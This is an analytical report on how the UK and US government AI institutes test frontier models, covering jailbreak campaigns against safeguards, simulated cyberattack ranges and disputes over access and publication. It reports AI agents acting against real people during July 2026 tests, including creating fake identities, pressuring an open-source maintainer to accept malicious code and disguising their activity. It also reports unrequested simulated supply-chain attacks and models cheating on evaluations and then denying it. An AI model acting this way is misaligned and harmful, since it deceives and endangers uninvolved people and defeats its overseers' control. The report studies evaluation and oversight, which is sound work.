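| UK AISI | Hours not given; work on the safeguards since May | One jailbreak got past every layer |
| FAR.AI, a research organisation | 80 hours in one week | No jailbreak that also gave high-quality answers |
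| 19 specialists with biology PhDs | About 380 hours in ten days | Three reports contained practically useful information, but the monitor would have blocked all three |
| People using a platform run by Gray Swan, a security company | 28,367 attempts | 277 good reports; OpenAI reviewed a sample of 60 and found no real breach of the full defence |

Only UK AISI produced a complete bypass without badly degrading the answers. This supports the case for long engagements with inside information but doesn't prove it, because UK AISI had more time, different staff and better access, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

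Inside access makes the results harder to interpret, because testers can succeed where a real attacker would fail. OpenAI says that some of UK AISI's findings would have been much harder for malicious users to make. A reader therefore can't treat the number of successful attacks as an estimate of how often criminals would succeed. Inside access still seems worthwhile when the aim is to find and repair faults.

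These collaborations gave testers much more access than the 2024 tests did. Of the nine kinds of access that Anderljung and colleagues listed, the institutes clearly had helpful-only models, separate parts of the deployed system and a good deal of background information. Neither company mentions letting the testers fine-tune the models or inspect their internals. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the testers also had training data, but neither company's account lists it.

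The testers also showed a strong searching attitude. They invented new attacks, changed them in response to each repair and examined the whole product. But they were trying to break the safeguards, so their work provides less evidence about the upper limit of what the models could do. Both institutes ran separate capability tests on GPT-5, but OpenAI's account of the government testing doesn't include the results.

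### What the repairs show

The best argument for this kind of testing is that it led to changes in products, often before release. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses exploited by the seven attacks on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards. There was no public evidence that the 2024 tests had led to comparable changes. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the extensive outside red-teaming of ChatGPT Agent as a practice that other developers could follow.

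OpenAI fixed the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent only after release, and it was still patching UK AISI's complete bypass of GPT-5's safeguards when it published that model's system card. OpenAI argued that anyone developing the bypass would have set off numerous warnings and eventually lost their account. It had some evidence for this from ChatGPT Agent. When it sent two days of red-teaming traffic through its enforcement process, staff banned every account that had been active. But bans work best against the person who develops an attack, because someone who gets a finished jailbreak from another person would make fewer failed attempts and might set off fewer warnings.

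Counting repairs also doesn't show how many faults remain. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that once OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities outside testers found, it became unclear how hard it would be to find new ones. Seven repairs could mean that the testers had found nearly all the vulnerabilities, or that they would have found seven more with another month.

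A better measure is the effort a skilled tester needs to find the next attack. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to develop one on the second. UK AISI thinks a novice would need far longer.

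This is encouraging, but it comes from comparing only two systems, which UK AISI doesn't name. UK AISI attributes the wider progress to new layers of protection and more work on finding and fixing jailbreaks, so we can't tell how much the government testing contributed. Safeguards in areas other than biology had improved much less. Seven hours is still only about one working day for an expert, and UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

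According to OpenAI, UK AISI found that the company's safeguards had become substantially stronger over the collaboration, and that universal attacks near the end required sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. This is plausible and fits the wider trend, but the public account of UK AISI's view comes from OpenAI, whose product was being judged.

### Helping a developer and judging it

UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant to inform governments about the risks of AI and to help developers make their systems more secure. CAISI's role is more focused on helping developers. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says the president told the centre to work with leading American developers to protect the private sector from security risks.

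These purposes can conflict. People who have spent months strengthening a safeguard may want to believe that it works, and may judge it by the problems they already know about. They also need the developer's goodwill to continue the work. Enron's auditor had a similar double role, although the institutes' staff work for governments and don't depend on consulting fees from the companies. There is no evidence that either institute softened a finding, but outsiders would struggle to notice if one had.

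Most of what the public knows about the tests comes from the developers. The institutes had published their own technical reports in 2024, but in September 2025 they issued only short statements that endorsed the collaborations and referred readers to the companies' posts for the findings. The agreements are unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether the institutes could have published a critical report without permission. OpenAI did disclose the unrepaired GPT-5 bypass, which suggests some candour, but this does not show that the institutes had the right to disclose it themselves.

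The companies and the institutes seem to have decided the scope together, with the companies setting some important parts of it. For the safeguard tests on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI supplied the biological queries that both institutes used, and its own policies defined what counted as misuse. Anthropic also shared its prohibited requests and evaluation criteria. One practical reason for this is that testers have to know what a safeguard is meant to block.

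However, testers who check whether a filter enforces a company's policy may never ask whether the policy leaves out something dangerous. OpenAI acknowledges that experts can disagree with where it draws the line. The institutes have the biological expertise to examine that question and may have raised it privately, but neither company reports what the institutes thought of its policy.

Access also remained voluntary, so Anthropic could provide unusually deep access in 2025 and still withhold a later model from UK AISI before release. It did so in 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

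On independence, the collaborations did well on who employed the testers but poorly on who controlled access and publication. The institutes could reduce the conflict between helping to repair safeguards and judging them by having a second team, uninvolved in the repairs, do the final test. That team could choose some of its own requests and publish how many hours it needed to defeat the released system, without revealing how the attack worked. UK AISI already publishes expert hours for systems it doesn't name.

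## The UK institute in 2026: deeper tests and interrupted access

In 2026, UK AISI published its own findings on named models, as it had in 2024. In 2025, the companies had reported most of the safeguard results themselves. The 2026 tests were harder, and the models did much better on them.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

In the first joint test, in late 2024, every model failed UK AISI's hacking challenges above apprentice level. No model had completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was solving them 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

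Each of these challenges tests one skill, but a real attack on a company takes many steps on many machines. UK AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to link the steps together by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it.

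Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score. It could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of that range, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

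In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally able, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts). The more informative result is that a model could now finish both ranges, since one success on each is enough to show that.

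UK AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks that it already had a way into. UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because its test ranges had no active defenders, lacked common defensive tools, and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. It also warned that undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they would no longer separate the best models.

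The pace of change makes this a continuing problem. UK AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. The first rate implies nearly threefold growth in a year and the second nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though UK AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

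The institute also looked for problems that no standard test covers. According to its list of publications, in February UK AISI developed an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In April it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and in July it reported on its attacks on the monitors that AI companies use internally. The testers kept inventing new questions as the models changed, which is close to the searching attitude that Anderljung and colleagues asked for.

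### GPT-6 Astra before its release

UK AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September. Some of the tests concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target relies on. On 28 September UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned activity of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were outside the task. The attacks could not reach anyone because the tests were simulated.

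OpenAI had been more favourable in Astra's system card, writing that Astra was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more severe misbehaviour.

Both results could be right, because OpenAI's simulation drew on the everyday work of its own staff, while UK AISI gave the model hacking tasks with a safeguard removed. A model may behave better on average but worse in one unusual situation, and an outside examiner is useful partly because it can choose to test that situation. But UK AISI published its finding 25 days after the release began, and the public doesn't know whether OpenAI had the finding in time to act on it.

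### The July runs on the live internet

UK AISI had seen a model attempt an attack on the real internet before it reported on Astra's simulated ones. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of its cyber evaluations acted against people and organisations unconnected with the test. UK AISI disclosed this on 4 August, and *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) described it as part of a growing series of such disclosures. Earlier in July, OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a different evaluation.

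The testers were comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, and ran seven models 122 times in total. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that they had deliberately made two choices that mattered later. They gave the agents live internet access, so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and they switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions:

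| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

(The nine runs for Mythos 5 and the figures in the last row follow from UK AISI's totals by subtraction.)

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people. Agents also cooperated. One left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

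UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. No agent broke out of the isolated machines on which the tests ran, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports. The agents did not need to break out to reach the internet, because the testers had already connected them to it.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one in five runs, but this isn't a good estimate of how often the model behaves this way. The runs influenced one another through the reused accounts, and in some of them a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. The mistake doesn't explain every case, since some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

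The instructions were also incomplete. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks agents could attack and several systems they could not, but included no rules for using the internet. UK AISI had assumed that models with alignment training would not need such rules.

In its technical report, which Willison quotes, UK AISI wrote that it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, and called its evidence on this mixed. Deceiving the maintainer to finish a task is more worrying if the agent knew the maintainer was real than if it mistook them for part of the exercise. On 23 October, UK AISI published a further investigation of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack.

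### The cost of deep access

Earlier objections to deep access were about theft and leaks, which mainly threaten the developer. In July, the people at risk were outside the test and had never agreed to take part. UK AISI admits that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on somebody being careful.

But the testers could have switched off the classifiers without allowing open internet access, and the case for switching them off is much stronger. Evaluators can't measure a model's full ability with the classifiers on. They wanted internet access mainly for downloading tools, and could presumably provide many of those through a restricted connection. The test would be a little less realistic, because a real attacker can look up anything, but it would still provide most of the information. The July runs are therefore a good reason to limit what a model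 under test can reach, but not to give evaluators only the public version.

Better monitoring would also have reduced the risk. UK AISI did not monitor the evaluation as it ran, and doing so might have blocked the first unsanctioned action. These actions began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until the morning of 28 July, when the institute's general security system flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

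The institute had some warning. In April UK AISI had reported that an agent in one of its own isolated environments identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. A week before the incident came to light, it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The tests covered five frontier models, most of which would not admit to cheating when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). UK AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement.

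Anthropic searched its records and found four other incidents, all in evaluations built by a single outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration by the partner had connected Claude to the real internet. UK AISI had opened its connection on purpose, so preventing misconfigurations alone would not address both causes.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July. The halt can't have covered every outside test, because UK AISI was still running Mythos 5 between 25 and 28 July, and eWeek describes it as a pause of some tests. On 31 August, Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had tightened containment and monitoring and resumed the evaluations after several weeks. It also accepted that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed to what happened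 at UK AISI.

UK AISI paused its own highest-risk cyber evaluations too. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. By then it had restricted internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations, and changed how it designs them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's technical authority on cybersecurity, helped with the changes.

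As a result, the riskiest tests stopped for about two months, during which OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. UK AISI doesn't say which tests of Astra it had to leave out or postpone. Besides costing money, deep access may therefore reduce an evaluator's testing time if an accident forces it to stop in the weeks before an important release.

UK AISI also said it intended to have METR review the incident. This seems sensible, because a government examiner, like a company, can have reasons to play down its mistakes.

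### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, four weeks after UK AISI's disclosure, without letting the institute test it first, although it had given similar American bodies access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* calls this the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. But Claude 3 seems to be an earlier case, since Anthropic reportedly released it in 2024 without first sharing it with the institute.

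Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available only to selected organisations in the United States. It said the model could do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that people might misuse. The company also said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to partners in the country and abroad.

Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, discussed the decision in a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that the institute spoke daily with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

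De Zoete also wrote that the institute's relationships allowed it to test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint. This is a weaker claim than saying it tests every frontier model. Testing a selection may be a reasonable way to use scarce staff, but only if the institute chooses which models to skip. In this case Anthropic made the choice, or the US government made it for the company.

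According to eWeek, Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic put on general release. UK AISI could presumably still examine Fable 5.1 as a customer, but that version blocks the sensitive work the institute most wants to measure.

Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 particularly needed an outside check. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but the company cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. UK AISI was unusually well placed to judge whether the new model was better, because it had watched Mythos 5 misbehave on the real internet and was building simulations of similar behaviour. However, its own pause would have prevented some of the riskiest tests in September even if Anthropic had given it the model.

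### The White House asks to go first

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report the next day to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard carried. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

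A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to review models and make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and that it had been the policy for every new frontier model.

It's unclear whether this policy explains the Mythos 5.1 decision. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the request led Anthropic to keep the model from British officials. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given UK AISI no explanation. The July incident might also have made Anthropic or US officials more cautious, though neither has publicly given it as a reason.

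Two of UK AISI's tests also fit poorly with a policy that covered every model. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted it to selected American organisations after a US review. It also tested GPT-6 Astra before release, at about the time Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. American agencies may have finished with those two models early enough for UK AISI to test them, or officials may have applied the policy unevenly.

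The security argument has some merit. UK AISI's own results suggest that a model like Mythos Preview could attack poorly defended networks, so a government that sees such a model early gains time to find and repair weaknesses in its systems. Each additional organisation with an unprotected version is also another place where someone might steal or misuse it. After July, US officials could reasonably have asked whether UK AISI's environment was safe enough.

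But the argument supports a short delay and strict security conditions better than it supports testing in only one country. It applies mainly to versions without safeguards. Foreign customers can use the version with safeguards once it is on general release, and keeping British testers away until then does not protect American systems from those customers. If the American review lasts until release day, "US first" leaves UK AISI no chance to have faults fixed before launch. A single government team may also miss things that another would find.

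The British government replied that "these risks do not stop at national borders" and that no country could tackle them alone. It said UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, but it did not say whether the institute had lost access to any particular model.

### The reversal, and whether access resumed

The dispute had been public for less than three weeks when the Telegraph reported, on 11 October, that the Trump administration had reversed its request, allowing American developers to give UK AISI early access again. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

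Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed the change the next day, and The Telegraph credited his lobbying for it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that Narayan, in his speech, credited a recent summit with King Charles for helping ministers and technology executives to talk. Neither government published any terms.

The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan said UK AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is weak evidence, because the White House request had reportedly concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Better evidence came on 1 December, when UK AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı* reports that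 OpenAI had released the model about two weeks earlier and said the institute had tested a pre-release version.

So access to OpenAI's models had resumed by then. It is less clear whether access to Anthropic's had. UK AISI's list of publications up to 26 October contains no evaluation of Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5, and press accounts of the December results name only OpenAI models. UK AISI may have tested Anthropic's newer models without publishing the results, but the reversal permits companies to share models and doesn't require them to.

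### A harder test, and what it cost

The December results came from a new range, Zero Energy, which UK AISI built to deal with some of the weaknesses it had admitted in April. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and automated software that protects its computers. Unlike in earlier ranges, the designers did not plant a path for the attacker to find. The models had to gain administrative control of the research section without guidance.

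GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on UK AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. UK AISI wrote that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on earlier ranges.

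The test still differs from an attack on a real company. Nobody watched the network or responded to alarms, and the testers switched off one Windows protection for technical reasons. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. The models' safeguards were off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them. UK AISI nevertheless regards the scores as lower bounds, because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could raise them.

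UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", de Zoete told the Guardian. The range took five months to build, whereas a median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, or roughly $2,000 for all 12 runs. The time of people who can design a difficult and realistic test was much scarcer here than computing power.

UK AISI's current budget and headcount are harder to establish. Bloomberg described it in September as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body but gave no figure. The taskforce's £100 million and the count of 30 or more technical researchers in UK AISI (2024) are too old to show the institute's resources in 2026. A grant programme for alignment research that the institute runs with outside partners reached £27 million in February 2026, but that money pays for other people's research, not the institute's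 own tests.

The institute's work is a better guide. In one year it built a much harder range, ran attempts of up to 100 million tokens, and studied safeguards, cheating and sabotage as well as hacking. The time pressure that limited the 2024 tests seems less severe, though UK AISI rarely says how long before a release it receives a model. Its resources compare well with those of any other testing arrangement so far, but its tests stop being useful almost as quickly as it can build them.

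The institute also did well on expertise. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build Zero Energy, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so the institute can draw on knowledge that few private evaluators have. The institute was weaker at running the tests. Configuration mistakes affected both the July runs and Zero Energy, and in July they may have contributed to actions against real people.

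### Who can say no

The 2026 record gives better evidence about control over results. In 2024 the institutes' least welcome finding was that Sonnet's safeguards were weak, a problem already well known in rival models. In 2026 UK AISI reported that one company's model accounted for 17 of 19 unsanctioned actions, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It published the OpenAI finding four days after news broke of the White House request, when it had an obvious interest in pleasing American companies. UK AISI was able to publish these findings in practice, but outsiders cannot check whether it has a right to do so because the agreements are still unpublished.

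Control over access is the weakest part of the arrangement. Anderljung and colleagues' test requires the developer to give up some of that control. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 at the US government's request, it did give some up, but to the government rather than to the examiner, UK AISI. UK AISI needed the agreement of both Anthropic and the US government, and had no legal power to overrule either.

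Britain regained access through lobbying and goodwill, so it could lose it again. Narayan came close to admitting this when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last. He replied that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about whether any result was permanent, NDTV Profit reported.

This dependence could affect the institute's judgement as well as its access. UK AISI is a directorate of the government's science department, and a minister negotiates with Washington on its behalf. Ministers who have just won back early access might not want the institute to publish a damaging report on an American model. There is no evidence that ministers have interfered, and the December results on GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that the institute is still willing to publish alarming findings.

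A British law could require developers to allow testing before they sell a model in Britain, so that a company couldn't refuse testing and still serve British customers. But such a law would have done little to compel testing of Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering that model to anyone in Britain.

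## The US testing centre in 2025 and 2026: wider agreements, fewer published results

UK AISI could publish alarming findings in 2026, but it could not be sure of getting access to the next model. The American centre had agreements with five leading developers by May, yet it seems to have published no assessment of any model after July.

The centre's everyday work changed relatively little when the Trump administration turned US AISI into CAISI in June 2025. Staff kept testing frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. NIST says their tasks also include assessing "adversary" systems, looking for backdoors in them, and tracking how the United States compares with its rivals. CAISI therefore tested American models when their developers agreed, and tested Chinese models without asking the developers for permission.

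### Tests that need no permission

CAISI can test open-weight models without a contract or the developer's consent, because anyone can download and run them. Several Chinese companies release such models. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from one of these companies, DeepSeek. It later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released that November. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1 and still behind the leading American models.

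The fullest account of how these tests work is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which draws on several of the tests from the DeepSeek report. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran the model on its own rented servers. It compared the results with those of American models whose outer filters were off, though the models could still refuse requests as their developers had trained them to. These were some of the scores:

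| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (public): attacking known flaws in browser software | 21.4% | 57.2% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| PortBench (private): rewriting programs in another programming language | 41.7% | 80.1% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public): repairing faults in real software | 75.3% | 89.6% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (public): graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% | 90.9% | 95.5% |

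Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept out of training data. GLM-5.2 was much closer to the American models on the public software test. Some of the public questions may have been in its training data, or the public test may be too easy to separate good models. Either way, readers who relied on Z.ai's claim would have overestimated the model.

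CAISI also combined 15 benchmarks into a single score for each model, using a method that psychologists developed for human exams. The method assumes that the chance of model $i$ solving task $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. CAISI worked out both from the results of 35 models. On its published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model with an even chance at some task would rise to about 91%. By this measure GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. A separate score for hacking put it level with Opus 4.6, which was about four months old.

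The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without giving a malicious reason. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. These results matter less than they would for a closed model, because anyone who runs their own copy can remove the refusals.

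These tests are as independent of the developer as any could be, since Z.ai controlled none of the four decisions that Anderljung and colleagues care about. The more plausible worry is that an American agency would like Chinese models to look bad. The GLM-5.2 report gives some reassurance. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's scores to check its setup, and used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the model's mathematics scores. It also reported that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. Other laboratories can download the same weights and repeat the public tests.

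However, testing without permission usually means testing after release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, and NIST published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July. By then nobody could recall the weights, so the findings could help buyers and officials but could not affect whether or how Z.ai released the model.

### The agreements of May 2026

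CAISI needed developers' cooperation to test American models before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its existing partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the renegotiated agreements were with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also says that every major American laboratory was now taking part, but Meta is not among the five companies with agreements.

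NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes testing before and after release. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, a wording that suggests some developers didn't, or didn't every time.

The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which suits questions that depend on secret knowledge. Experts from other agencies can join an evaluation and regularly comment on the work through the TRAINS Taskforce. Few private evaluators could bring together that range of knowledge, so the arrangement does well on expertise.

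It is harder to judge how much control the companies kept, because the announcement doesn't specify how long before a release CAISI receives a model, whether a company can exclude a subject from testing, or who decides what to publish. All the agreements are voluntary, so a company can presumably leave. CAISI's position was not secure either, since no law established it permanently.

The announcement's stated aims are to share information, encourage companies to improve their products voluntarily, and make sure the government understands what AI can do. They do not include informing the public. Even before the White House intervened, CAISI seems to have published only a small share of its 40 or more evaluations. The known reports are mainly those on the two joint tests of 2024 and the series on Chinese models.

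### The order to stop publishing

President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI on 2 June 2026. The following week, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal article based on unnamed sources, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies.

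The same sources said White House officials had already made CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. A presidential memo on national security, published the same week as the order, had a section that gave security officials a role in dealing with AI threats but left out CAISI. Some officials thought the order had set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

The halt either had exceptions or did not take full effect at once. CAISI released its GLM-5.2 assessment in July. Six days later it published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with UK AISI of another Moonshot AI model. Both reports were about Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report included scores for American models only for comparison, and it discussed no unreleased American models.

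Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. On 8 November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. In late November the centre's web page still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment as its news. This fits AP's account but is weak evidence for it, because the page also left out the later Kimi K3 study.

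The public therefore learned most about models that anyone could download and test, and least about unreleased American models, which almost nobody outside the companies can examine.

### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

The June order also required agencies to design a voluntary testing framework. Developers could use it to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* adds that the order expressly did not authorise compulsory licences or approvals for new models.

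*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had completed the framework by its deadline. The tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Axios reported the same day that the White House would not publish the framework, according to a critical post by Londoño (2026) for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

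The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get the details, and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then wrote to say that it would not produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Without the text, outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers, who runs the tests, or what happens after a bad result. They also don't know whether 30 days is typical. That is the longest the government can have a model before other partners do, whereas Anderljung and colleagues asked for at least six months of scrutiny. A test that used all 30 days could still be good if the evaluators knew the developer's earlier models well, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

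The provision about other partners may help explain why the White House later asked companies to withhold models from Britain until American testers had finished. If so, an unpublished American document affected what the British government could test, and British officials may not have been able to read it.

### Who runs the centre, and with what money

The White House had started to take control of the centre before it stopped the reports. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became director and lost the job after four days. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take it. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

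A conflict of interest would have been a fair concern, because an evaluator who owns shares in a company has a reason to go easy on it, and a former employee may keep some loyalty even after selling them. But giving up the shares had dealt with the most obvious part of the problem. A dispute between the government and one company is a poor reason to choose who tests that company's models, because the next director may learn from it which findings the government would welcome.

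Chris Fall succeeded Burns and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then became acting director as well, and the centre still had no permanent director in November. An acting director with another full-time job has less time to argue for the centre's funding or to defend an unwelcome finding.

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Reuters' summary, carried by CNA. A Commerce Department official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to run the centre with him. That would have been around April, the month Burns left.

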